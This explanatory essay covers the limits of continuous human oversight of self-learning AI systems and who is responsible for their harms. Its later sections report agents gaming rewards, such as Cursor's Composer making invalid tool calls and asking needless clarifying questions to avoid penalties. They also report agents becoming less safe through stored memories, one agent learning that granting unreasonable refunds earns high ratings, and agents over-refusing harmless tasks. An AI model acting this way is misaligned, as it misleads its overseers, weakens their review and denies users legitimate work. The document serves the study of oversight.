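# Why people cannot continuously supervise AI systems that keep learning, and who is responsible for what those systems do

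## The argument and the terms it uses

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that at least one person monitors an AI system, judges what it does and can step in when it goes wrong. Many rules for AI depend on it. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight as a primary way of reducing risk. Such rules make sense only if a person can keep up with the system. Since the early 2000s, philosophers and lawyers have doubted that people can keep up with systems that go on learning in use, and have asked who should answer for harm that nobody could have prevented.

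Andreas Matthias made an early and much-cited version of the argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He held that the ordinary way of deciding who is responsible for what a machine does fails for learning machines, and that putting an expert in charge of each one will not solve the problem.

### The traditional rule and where it breaks down

The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does when it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. Matthias explains this rule in terms of control. An operating manual describes how the device will behave under given conditions, so by providing it the manufacturer transfers control to the operator, who can then use the device predictably. Common knowledge can serve as the manual. Everyone knows how a candle behaves, so a man who burns down his house with one is responsible for the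 fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles do not ordinarily explode.

The rule has always left nobody responsible in a few cases. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control during a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society covers the cost through taxes or insurance.

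Matthias then gives the vehicle a program that learns. Each time the vehicle crosses a stretch of ground, the program stores a video image of the terrain and an estimate of how hard the crossing was. When the camera later picks up similar terrain, the program retrieves the estimate and can steer around the difficult parts. The vehicle again falls into a hole, but this time the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the data behind the turn entered the machine only after it reached Mars. Neither branch of the rule applies, because the operator could not have predicted the turn from a manual and the manufacturer delivered a machine without a flaw.

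Matthias gives the example of an adaptive lift in an office tower. Its control software learns traffic patterns by trial and error and keeps adjusting its own parameters, so if a conference fills one floor for a week, idle cars start waiting there. One day the lift leaves an executive standing on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which proves costly. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach an optimum in the long run, but that does not rule out a long wait on a particular day. A system that learns by trial and error has to try things that turn out badly, so Matthias regards its errors as a precondition of learning, whereas under the traditional rule they would suggest a defect.

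Matthias concedes in a note that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without adequate warning of their dangers. He sets this aside as a different point, but it allows for what philosophers call tracing, which means holding a person responsible for a later event they did not control because of an earlier choice they did control.

### Why an expert beside the machine is no remedy for Matthias

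Matthias rejects expert supervision as a solution to the problem that nobody controls the machine when it acts. His example is a system that identifies lung cancer cells in biopsy images, meant for rural areas without a senior pathologist. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. Matthias calls this the trivial solution and rejects it because the system would not be needed if an expert were always available to check it.

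He concludes that in a growing number of situations, supervision by a human expert is impossible "either in principle or for economic reasons". Sometimes the machine has information that the operator lacks, as with radar-based flight control or a car's navigation computer. Sometimes it works too fast and handles too many variables for anyone to control it in real time, as with the controller for 16 lifts in a 90-floor building or the computer that runs a nuclear power plant. The economic reason, from the remark about the pathologist, is that putting an expert beside every copy of the machine would defeat the purpose of having it.

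These grounds are not equally strong. Speed is the hardest to get around, because no amount of training lets a person check thousands of adjustments as they occur. But it rules out only step-by-step checking, and a person could still watch the overall state of the plant. The strength of the cost argument depends on the machine, since employing an expert for each one may be absurd for lifts but reasonable for weapons. Matthias classes the cancer machine as a case of informational advantage, which seems wrong on his own description, because a senior pathologist could check the slides but none lives nearby.

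None of the three depends on learning, either. A control computer with a fixed program is just as fast. If the system learns, the supervisor's idea of its normal behaviour may also stop being accurate. Matthias discusses this mainly as a problem for the manufacturer, who can no longer predict how the product will behave.

### Two claims and the premise that joins them

Matthias's conclusion contains two claims that need separate tests. The supervision claim is that no person can follow such a system's actions as they happen and correct each one. The responsibility claim is that no person can then justly bear responsibility for the harm. Experiments, engineering and budgets are relevant to the supervision claim. The responsibility claim is a moral one, and it follows only with a further premise, that a responsible person must have had control, in a suitable sense, over the behaviour and its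 consequences. Matthias takes this premise from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. By control he means knowing the relevant facts, being able to decide freely, and having real alternatives to choose from.

His reasoning can then be set out in steps.

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it.
2. The manufacturer lacks control, because the machine's behaviour now depends on experience that the manufacturer could not foresee.
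3. The operator lacks control, because the operator neither commanded the action nor could supervise it.
4. Nobody else had control.
5. Therefore nobody is responsible.

The result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems someone should answer although no one meets the conditions for being responsible. The argument uses the supervision claim only in step 3. A reader can fully accept that claim and still reject the conclusion, either by denying step 1, as several critics do, or by counting the earlier decision to release or use the machine as enough control. Better supervision would not guarantee that we could tell who is responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes the older "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an accident that it is hard to say who was responsible for what. This problem arises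 even with machines that don't learn.

Matthias adds the premise that society cannot do without these machines, because simpler programs cannot explore planets or direct traffic. Without that premise, the responsibility gap could equally be a reason to stop using the machines.

Matthias writes about manufacturers and operators. Later writers mostly refer instead to developers, who build or train the system, and deployers, who put it to use. The terms do not match exactly, because Matthias's "operator" can be either the organisation that runs the machine or the employee at the controls, and those two may deserve very different treatment after an accident.

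### Learning before and after release

Nearly every current AI system has learned, in the sense that its developer trained it on examples instead of writing out each rule. Conventionally, the developer finishes the training, tests the system and releases it. The system then runs on fixed weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. Matthias notes that nobody can read a neural network's knowledge directly, so developers have to feed it test patterns and infer what it has learned from the output. But while the weights stay fixed, earlier test results are still evidence about the system in use.

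A self-learning system is an AI system whose behaviour keeps changing after release because of what it encounters. The change can come from altered weights, retraining on new data, or stored memory that the system uses later. In Matthias's examples, a lift alters its parameters, while a Mars vehicle needs only memory. The vehicle's program can stay as the programmer wrote it while its collection of terrain images grows. Matthias concludes that even indirect testing is incomplete for systems that learn in operation, because what the tester is trying to measure keeps changing.

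By this definition, the cancer machine is a doubtful example. Matthias describes how it learns to recognise diseased cells, but he doesn't describe it learning anything more after a clinic installs it, and he assumes its limits are clear in advance. The example shows what happens when no expert is available, which is a different problem from changing behaviour.

### Approving actions and watching them

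Supervision can mean that a person approves each action before it takes effect ("in the loop"), or that a person watches the system act and intervenes when something looks wrong ("on the loop"). *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts a taxonomy from Baum and Laux that distinguishes the two by their causal role. The approver's contribution is constitutive, because the process produces no output without it. The watcher's contribution is corrective. The process runs by default, even if the watcher falls asleep, but the watcher can prevent, change or override the result.

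*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. With the cancer machine, a pathologist in the loop would sign every diagnosis before the patient heard it. A pathologist on the loop would see diagnoses as they went out and recall the suspicious ones, and one over the loop would review the error rate each quarter. Writers use these terms loosely, however. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, for example, applies "human in the loop" to almost any active human role in developing or operating a system, including labelling data.

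Continuous supervision means that a person follows a system's actions as they happen and can stop or correct each one. Approvers and watchers both do this, but the quarterly reviewer does not. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own data protection authority, concentrates on supervising systems in live use, on the ground that a person can still step in before an output takes effect.

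The distinction matters most for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. A developer can make an agent halt and ask permission at every step, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* literally overstates the difficulty when it calls approval of every action of a long-running agent "impossible by construction". But the deployer would then need a person to attend to the agent full time, which is the same objection Matthias raises about the pathologist.

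### Responsibility, liability and accountability

Moral responsibility concerns praise and blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of it share three conditions: a causal connection to the outcome with some control over it, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. The control condition requires that the person could have influenced what happened, and the knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what might happen. Self-learning systems make both harder to meet, since a developer may be unable to foresee what the system will learn and an operator may be unable to act in time.

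Legal liability is exposure to adverse legal consequences for something a person or organisation did or failed to do, often a duty to pay compensation. Under strict liability, a party must pay for harm even without proof of fault. Accountability is broader and covers future conduct as well as past conduct. The OECD's AI principle *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* describes it as an expectation that guides conduct, lets people explain their decisions, and implies acting to secure a better outcome next time. Helen Nissenbaum, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warned that the search for a liable party tends to end once somebody pays, so nobody else has to answer for the harm. Accountability in her sense extends to everyone connected with the outcome.

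Matthias says in his opening note that he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together. This makes his conclusion seem broader than his argument can support, because control is a much more natural condition for blame than for compensation. In his example of a remotely steered vehicle, nobody is to blame for the loss, but society still pays for it. Similarly, a legislature could make manufacturers compensate every stranded lift passenger without claiming that they controlled the lift. Whether it should do so is a policy question that the control condition does not settle.

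### Albert and Brown's threshold

Twenty years later, Albert and Brown (2024), in *Beyond the Iudex Threshold*, drew a different conclusion from much the same worry. E. Jason Albert is a corporate privacy officer and Jessica Brown a deputy attorney general of Nevada. They say an AI system crosses the "Iudex Threshold" (*iudex* is Latin for judge) when it can make judgments that go beyond its initial programming and that its creators therefore did not intend. Their example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter to learn from its conversations with users. Users soon taught it racist and sexist abuse, and Microsoft took it down. A shop's chatbot with prewritten answers could not have learned abuse this way. Albert and Brown grant that Microsoft should have expected those users, but they doubt that it could have prepared for every other group that might have tried to manipulate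 Tay next.

The threshold is less clear than its name suggests. Albert and Brown place ChatGPT's ordinary answers below it, but they also mention, as a failure like Tay's, a conversation in which a chatbot pressed a *New York Times* reporter to leave his wife. They draw the line by what a system's creators expected, so a system whose weights are fixed at release can still cross it by producing output its creators did not anticipate.

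They write that human oversight "is sustainable only where the AI acts in ways anticipated by its creators". Yet they conclude that the law should require continuous human oversight of systems past the threshold, where by their own account people cannot sustain it, and should ban the most dangerous uses. They reach this conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. Liability cannot rest on intent, they argue, because the creator did not intend the judgment and the machine has no intentions. Strict liability would discourage developers from building learning systems at all, and disclosing the training data reveals little about how a system will later change. They think only a person can supply the conscience that the machine lacks. The form of oversight may vary, from a human check before a weapon fires to later review of a sample of credit decisions.

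Their treatment of accountability has the same tension. They want oversight so that the law can hold a human accountable, but soon after, they deny that oversight solves the problem of accountability. They credit other scholars with the observation that the person in the loop may not have enough control over the system.

The EDPS describes a similar difficulty with automated decisions in general, whether or not the system learns. It says one flawed assumption about oversight is that systems will stay within conditions set in advance. When they leave those conditions, it considers human judgment essential, but only if the operator has enough time to react and an interface that allows intervention. Matthias chose the lift controller and the nuclear plant as examples because their operators do not have that time.

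## How learning after release makes the supervisor's knowledge out of date

A supervisor with enough time to react still has to know what normal behaviour looks like. That knowledge comes from testing the system and working with it, and both show how the system behaved at the time. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, treats a system's output as a draw from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), where x is the input and z is the system's internal state, including its weights, stored memories and the conversation so far. The state z is fixed in a frozen system but changes with experience in a self-learning one, so a test from March may describe a state the system is no longer in by June.

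### Four ways a released system changes

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to make actions that earned a high reward more likely. Developers usually do this before release, on simulated tasks. Cursor, which makes a code editor, also does it after release, using its customers' responses. Its Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. With these rewards, the model does best by showing a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The method needs data from the same version that it is adjusting, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can adjust the weights again. In September 2025, one cycle took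 1.5 to 2 hours, on a service that handled over 400 million requests a day.

The developer can keep a copy of every version and compare their test scores and acceptance rates. But the weights are as unreadable as Matthias said, and software that explains a model's decisions is of limited help. Berber and Srećković (2023) point out in *When something goes wrong* that such software performs different calculations from the model it explains, and that nobody can tell how much the two differ.

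Retraining on user data also changes the weights, but in separate batches. The developer collects records from use, trains a new version on them, tests it and then replaces the old version with it. Datawizz (2026), a company that sells software for such retraining, gives the example of a customer-support model. When staff edit a suggested reply or a customer reopens a ticket, the software turns that event into training data. A supervisor can read a sample of this data before the new version goes live, but the data alone do not determine how that version will behave. Berber and Srećković note that training on the same examples in a different order can produce a model that behaves differently.

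An update can also damage something that used to work. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) studied models that predict when machines at Bosch will need maintenance, using five years of data on 25 product configurations. The models had to learn each new configuration without "forgetting", or getting worse at the earlier ones. Factories often cannot keep all their old sensor data because the machines produce too much of it, so they cannot retrain on everything and presumably have fewer old cases for testing a new version. Methods designed to limit forgetting reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to let such models keep learning.

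An AI agent can also learn while its weights stay fixed, by writing notes about finished tasks and retrieving the relevant ones later. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes the input for a new task x as [x; M(x)], where M(x) is the notes the agent retrieves. Some agents also store skills, which are reusable instructions or short programs. A supervisor can read all of this because it is text or code, but it is harder to predict what the agent will do after retrieving it.

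The last channel operates within a single long task. The model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, fills with its earlier steps, tool results and the user's replies, which influence what it does next. The effect disappears when the session ends. A supervisor with enough time can read the whole record, but tests on short tasks are weak evidence of how the model will behave at the nine-hundredth step of a long one. Pacchiardi and colleagues report that current language models lose ability and become easier to talk out of their safety rules as a session goes on. This channel may become more important. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out the argument that a large enough context window could hold the equivalent of an employee's first six months at work, which would make updates to the weights unnecessary.

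### What a clean test record supports

Suppose a supervisor checks n cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n. After 100 cases without a failure, the failure rate could be as high as 3%, and after 3,000 it could be as high as 0.1%. This bound depends on the checked cases resembling those the system will handle and on the supervisor noticing every failure. It also depends on all n cases coming from the same version of the system.

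Suppose a system decides 10,000 insurance claims a day, and a supervisor checks 100 of them and never finds a mistake. If the system is frozen, the supervisor will have checked 3,000 cases after 30 days, which puts the upper bound on its error rate at 0.1%, or 10 wrong decisions a day. If the system updates every night, each version gets only 100 checks, so the bound never falls below about 3%, or 300 wrong decisions a day. To reach 0.1%, the supervisor would have to check 3,000 claims every day. With a two-hour update cycle like the one Jain describes, each version would get only about eight of the day's 100 checks, and the exact formula gives a bound of about 31%.

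When the system updates nightly, the month's record still supports a bound of about 0.1% on the average failure rate of the 30 versions. But the average would also be 0.1% if 29 versions never failed and one failed 3% of the time, so the record cannot rule out that one day's version was much less reliable than the rest. It also provides no bound for the version created by tonight's update.

The supervisor can apply the whole record to the current version only by assuming that the versions are alike. This assumption is reasonable when each update is small, the old and new versions give nearly the same answers on a large fixed set of tests that includes the dangerous cases, and earlier updates of the same kind have never caused a sudden change. A computer can run thousands of test cases overnight, so the tests need not depend on the supervisor's 100 checks. This works well if a program can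 detect failures, as it often can with code, and less well if a person has to judge each answer.

A supervisor's knowledge of a system can go out of date even when every update is small. Each version may closely resemble the one before while the latest is far from the one the developer first tested, so comparing today's version with yesterday's is not enough. If each customer's copy builds up its own memory, a check on one copy is also weak evidence about another. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that evaluators should ideally test a system after every adaptation, but they consider this infeasible when the system adapts often and separately for each user. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at the company, says that people base their trust in current AI on static weights: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." A system that keeps changing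 upsets that expectation.

### Measurements before and after learning

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents before and after several kinds of self-improvement. They use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that has unintended and undesirable results. Zhao and colleagues focused on memory and tested seven models whose weights never changed. The table gives some of the results. "Harmful compliance" is the share of harmful requests that the agent carried out.

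| Study | What changed | Model and measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Stored strategies | Qwen3-Coder-480B, refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Shao and colleagues | Stored strategies | Qwen3-Coder-480B, harmful compliance | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Shao and colleagues | Order of work steps | Qwen2.5-72B, refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Stored experience | GPT-4o, harmful compliance in a web browser | 37% | 50% |
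| Zhao and colleagues | Stored experience | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, harmful compliance in a web browser | 17% | 23% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Stored experience | DeepSeek-V3.2, harmful compliance in a simulated household | 24.5% | 36.4% |

For the first two rows, the agent worked through a set of real software problems three times and summarised the strategies that had helped. Shao and colleagues then asked it for malicious code, with those summaries in its context. For the third row, an automated search rearranged the agent's work steps over 20 rounds to improve its results on ordinary programming tasks. In the winning arrangement, the agent made three independent attempts and then chose among the answers. The selection step favoured detailed answers, which tend to do more harm when the request is harmful, even though the arrangement looked harmless.

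Shao and colleagues also tested models that had changed their own weights by training on practice material they had generated. Safety scores fell for all of these models. Two of them went through 200 training steps with a safety test after every ten, and their scores declined gradually.

A memory experiment produced a much more abrupt change. A customer-service agent dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became unsafe. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. The experiment covered one model in one scenario with ten questions at a time, so it can't be used to estimate how common such jumps are. But it is a clear counterexample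 to the assumption that versions are alike, since a supervisor who relied on 50 stable rounds would have been wrong by the next test.

Zhao and colleagues built the memories from harmless tasks only, but harmful compliance still rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark, by between 1.8 and 14 percentage points. Because long inputs can degrade a model's performance, the researchers also tried replacing the notes with extra instructions of the same length. In this part of the study, GPT-4o's rate on the browser tasks rose from 37% to 51% with the notes, but was 38% with the extra instructions. The increase therefore came mostly, if not entirely, from the content of the notes. In the cases where a safe response had become unsafe, the researchers found that most of the notes described how to get a task done. An agent that retrieves several such notes becomes more inclined to act, including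 when it should refuse.

This limits what a supervisor can learn by reading an agent's memory file. Even if every entry is harmless on its own, the agent can become less safe when it retrieves them together. Zhao and colleagues found that the effect grew as the agent retrieved more entries.

Learning can also make a system too cautious. When Zhao and colleagues let agents store examples of refusing harmful tasks, the agents complied with fewer harmful requests but also began to refuse harmless ones. Shao and colleagues' remedies only partly worked. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. A short round of safety training after self-training raised one model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, also below its starting level.

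These results come from laboratory tests of 2025 models. The tests were written to provoke harmful behaviour, and another AI model scored many of them. The results show that ordinary learning can weaken safety behaviour without an attacker, but they do not measure how often this happens in commercial use. The best evidence from a product is *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, in which Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions and replaces it as often as every five hours. Cursor tests each new version for serious regressions before releasing it.

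Composer still learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling, and changed the reward. A programmer watching Composer work would probably have seen nothing wrong with any single question and would not have seen the aggregate figures that revealed the problem.

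### When approvals become training data

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes how supervision could gradually weaken when a system learns from its supervisor's decisions. A tired supervisor may quickly approve a doubtful plan that an alert one would question, because the explanation reads well. If the developer counts every approval as a success, training will favour whatever wins quick approval, such as confident summaries and simplified plans. These are harder to review critically, so later approvals involve less judgement, and the next round of training uses those approvals. This can happen unintentionally whenever the developer wants correct action but measures approval.

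Jain's simplified reward illustrates the effect. Suppose alert programmers accept a certain kind of suggestion 20% of the time. Showing it earns an expected reward of 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05, so the model learns to withhold it. If tired programmers accept the same kind of suggestion 30% of the time, the expected reward becomes +0.05 and the model learns to show it, even though the suggestion is no better.

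Fatigue could also have the opposite effect. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* demonstrates a similar method for code suggestions. Its software records a rejection if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds, so a distracted user would teach the model to suggest less. The proposed loop is more plausible for an agent that stops and asks for permission, because a careless click would count as approval.

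So far the loop is only a proposal. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls it "potential" and reports no measurement of it. Cursor's experience confirms that a company can train a released model on users' reactions and that the model can then exploit flaws in the reward. But the flaws Jackson and colleagues describe were in how Cursor calculated the reward, and nothing in their account suggests that tired users caused them. They also argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulation because they are trying to get work done, so each attempt to cheat becomes a bug report. Their argument is convincing for failures that users notice, but the loop concerns the ones they miss. Cursor also measures whether an edit stays in the codebase, which depends less on how attentive the programmer was when approving it. To observe the loop, researchers would have to track how carefully people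 review an agent's work and how the agent's output changes over successive updates, and then link the two.

### Which systems learn after release

The weights of most large language models do not change while people use them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did well has no effect on its weights. The main technical obstacle to updating weights during use is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network has already learned. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* describes language models as "deployed as mostly static artifacts". Pacchiardi and colleagues say that changing weights in response to use is still being researched, while adaptation within a session and stored memory are already widely used. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, treats models that update themselves during use as a possibility for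 policymakers to prepare for.

Cursor is an exception, or nearly one. Its models do not update themselves during a conversation, since the company trains, tests and releases each version centrally. But a user who returns later the same day may be working with a different model. Jain calls the approach unusual and says that most other providers release a new model every few months. Outside language models, products that update a model's weights are already on sale for some narrow tasks. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that MVTec, which makes industrial image-recognition software, has added a feature for adapting its models to changing production conditions.

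Matthias claims that a machine's behaviour depends on experience its manufacturer could not foresee. If this refers only to experience that changes the model's weights, it is true of fewer systems than it may seem. It is true of many more if stored memory also counts, as it does in his example of the Mars vehicle. An agent that keeps notes can change considerably within a week, even though its underlying model is frozen and the model's version number stays the same.

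The argument is much weaker for a frozen model without memory. If the supervisor in the insurance example kept checking 100 claims a day for 90 days without finding a mistake, the record would support an upper bound of about 0.03% on the error rate. That record stops applying when the provider replaces the model or when incoming claims no longer resemble the earlier ones. Long sessions are still a problem, because even a model with fixed weights responds to whatever has accumulated in its context.

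A model's behaviour can change slightly even when its version is fixed. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning*, part of its documentation for Claude models, that the weights behind a given model ID will not change. It adds that changes to the surrounding software, including the safety classifiers and the logic for sampling outputs, occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. For some earlier models, Anthropic also offers shorter aliases that point to the most recent snapshot, so a deployer who uses one may receive a new version without choosing it. Deployers can avoid most of these changes by specifying an exact version and switching memory off, but they then give up the ability to adapt, which was the reason for updating the models in the Bosch study.

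## Why attention fails during long supervision

A supervisor can know exactly how a system should behave and still miss the moment when it goes wrong. In the 1940s the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in a watch, so the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test. His subjects watched a pointer step around a clock face and had to notice when it occasionally jumped two steps instead of one. Their detections fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session.

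Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews about 75 years of research on it and mentions similar declines in rats and jumping spiders. Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call during the watch or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive made no difference.

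### Why reviewers miss rare faults

Detections can fall because the watcher has become worse at telling faults from normal events, or because the watcher now wants stronger evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these causes. It assumes that each item gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it looks, which the theory treats as a number x. For harmless items, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For faulty items the mean is d′ ("d prime"), which measures the reviewer's sensitivity. The reviewer reports a fault when x exceeds a threshold k. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then:

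share of faults caught = 1 − Φ(k − d′)

share of harmless items flagged = 1 − Φ(k)

A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should report a fault whenever the item is more likely to be faulty than harmless. If a share p of all items is faulty, this happens when x is at least (1 − p)/p times as probable for a faulty item as for a harmless one. With these distributions the ratio of the two probabilities is exp(d′x − d′²/2), so the best threshold is:

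k = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

The rarer the faults, the higher the threshold. For a reviewer with d′ = 2, the formulas give these results:

| Share of items that are faulty | Threshold k | Faults caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling faulty items from harmless ones in every row, but misses 16% of the faults when they are common and 90% when they are rare. Missing most of the rare faults is sensible if all mistakes are equally bad, but not if a missed fault could wipe a company's database. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold when 1% of items are faulty drops to 1.80, and the reviewer catches 58% of the faults while flagging 3.6% of the harmless items.

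Radiologists show the same pattern, though less extremely. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the ordinary work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Cancers still made up only about 1% of the cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted ones. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed. The laboratory reading was also obviously a test, but any difference in motivation should have favoured the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

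Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people needed considerably more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell whether a target was present did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts in this threshold, so publication bias may have inflated the average. The shift was also larger when people were told after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so reviewers learn to expect nothing. The feedback that kept Mackworth's subjects alert may therefore make a reviewer more reluctant to report a rare fault.

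Researchers disagree about what changes as a watch goes on. According to Klein and Feltmate, the threshold for reporting a signal usually rises, but since 1963 psychologists have argued over whether sensitivity also falls. See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental conditions in 1995 and found that it usually did. Critics replied that the calculation can show a false decline when people raise very few false alarms, and some later analyses suggest instead that the watcher stops responding altogether for periods. Klein and Feltmate think that some of the reported declines are artefacts but that it would be wrong to dismiss them all. The answer affects which remedy to choose, because changing what a reviewer expects can lower the threshold but won't help someone who has stopped watching.

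### Bainbridge's ironies and automation bias

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) applied Mackworth's findings to industrial plants that run automatically until something goes wrong. Designers may automate a plant because they consider its operator unreliable, but they still leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which often include watching for rare faults. Bainbridge wrote that nobody can keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, so an automatic alarm has to detect the faults. But then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can copy down figures without taking them in.

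Bainbridge's claim that such monitoring is impossible is stronger than Mackworth's results, since his subjects' detections fell by only about a tenth in the first half hour and a break could restore them. But she also argued, as Matthias did two decades later, that even an alert operator cannot check a fast computer's decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear how the operator could know which decisions to reject.

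Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, can cause mistakes even in the first minute of a shift. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots had error rates of around 55% even though information that would have exposed the system's mistake was available. It adds that the EU's AI Act requires overseers to stay alert to this bias. Mackworth found that telling people to concentrate didn't work, so such a requirement is unlikely to achieve much by itself.

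### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a controlled experiment on people who supervise an AI agent by approving its actions one at a time. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic compared people's answers with the decisions of an automated classifier meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

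A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were joining a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the experiment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the text had changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

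The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the automated reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat throughout. The automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked only six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the automated reviewer alone.

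The fall from 17% to 5% is what the vigilance decrement would predict, but the decrement explains only a small part of the failure. Testers who saw the dangerous command early, before they had time to get tired, still approved it 83% of the time.

The exact figures warrant caution. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome, since the same article announced that automated review would become the default on several of its paid plans a week later. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, and someone protecting their own files might try harder. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes an argument that motivation and effort, more than sensory fatigue, lead people to raise their thresholds.

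Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people. If the command appeared after a set time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would include more people who click quickly. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains that a detection rate depends on both sensitivity and the threshold, so the rate alone cannot show which of them changed. The missing figure also makes the comparison with the automated reviewer incomplete, since a program that blocked every command would score 100%.

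In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) finds it entirely believable that automated review works better than constant requests for approval, but he points out that the automated reviewer still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment with the testers.

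*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, provides some independent support. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, which was not significantly different from the 67% among other developers. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70% versus 43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven types of action.

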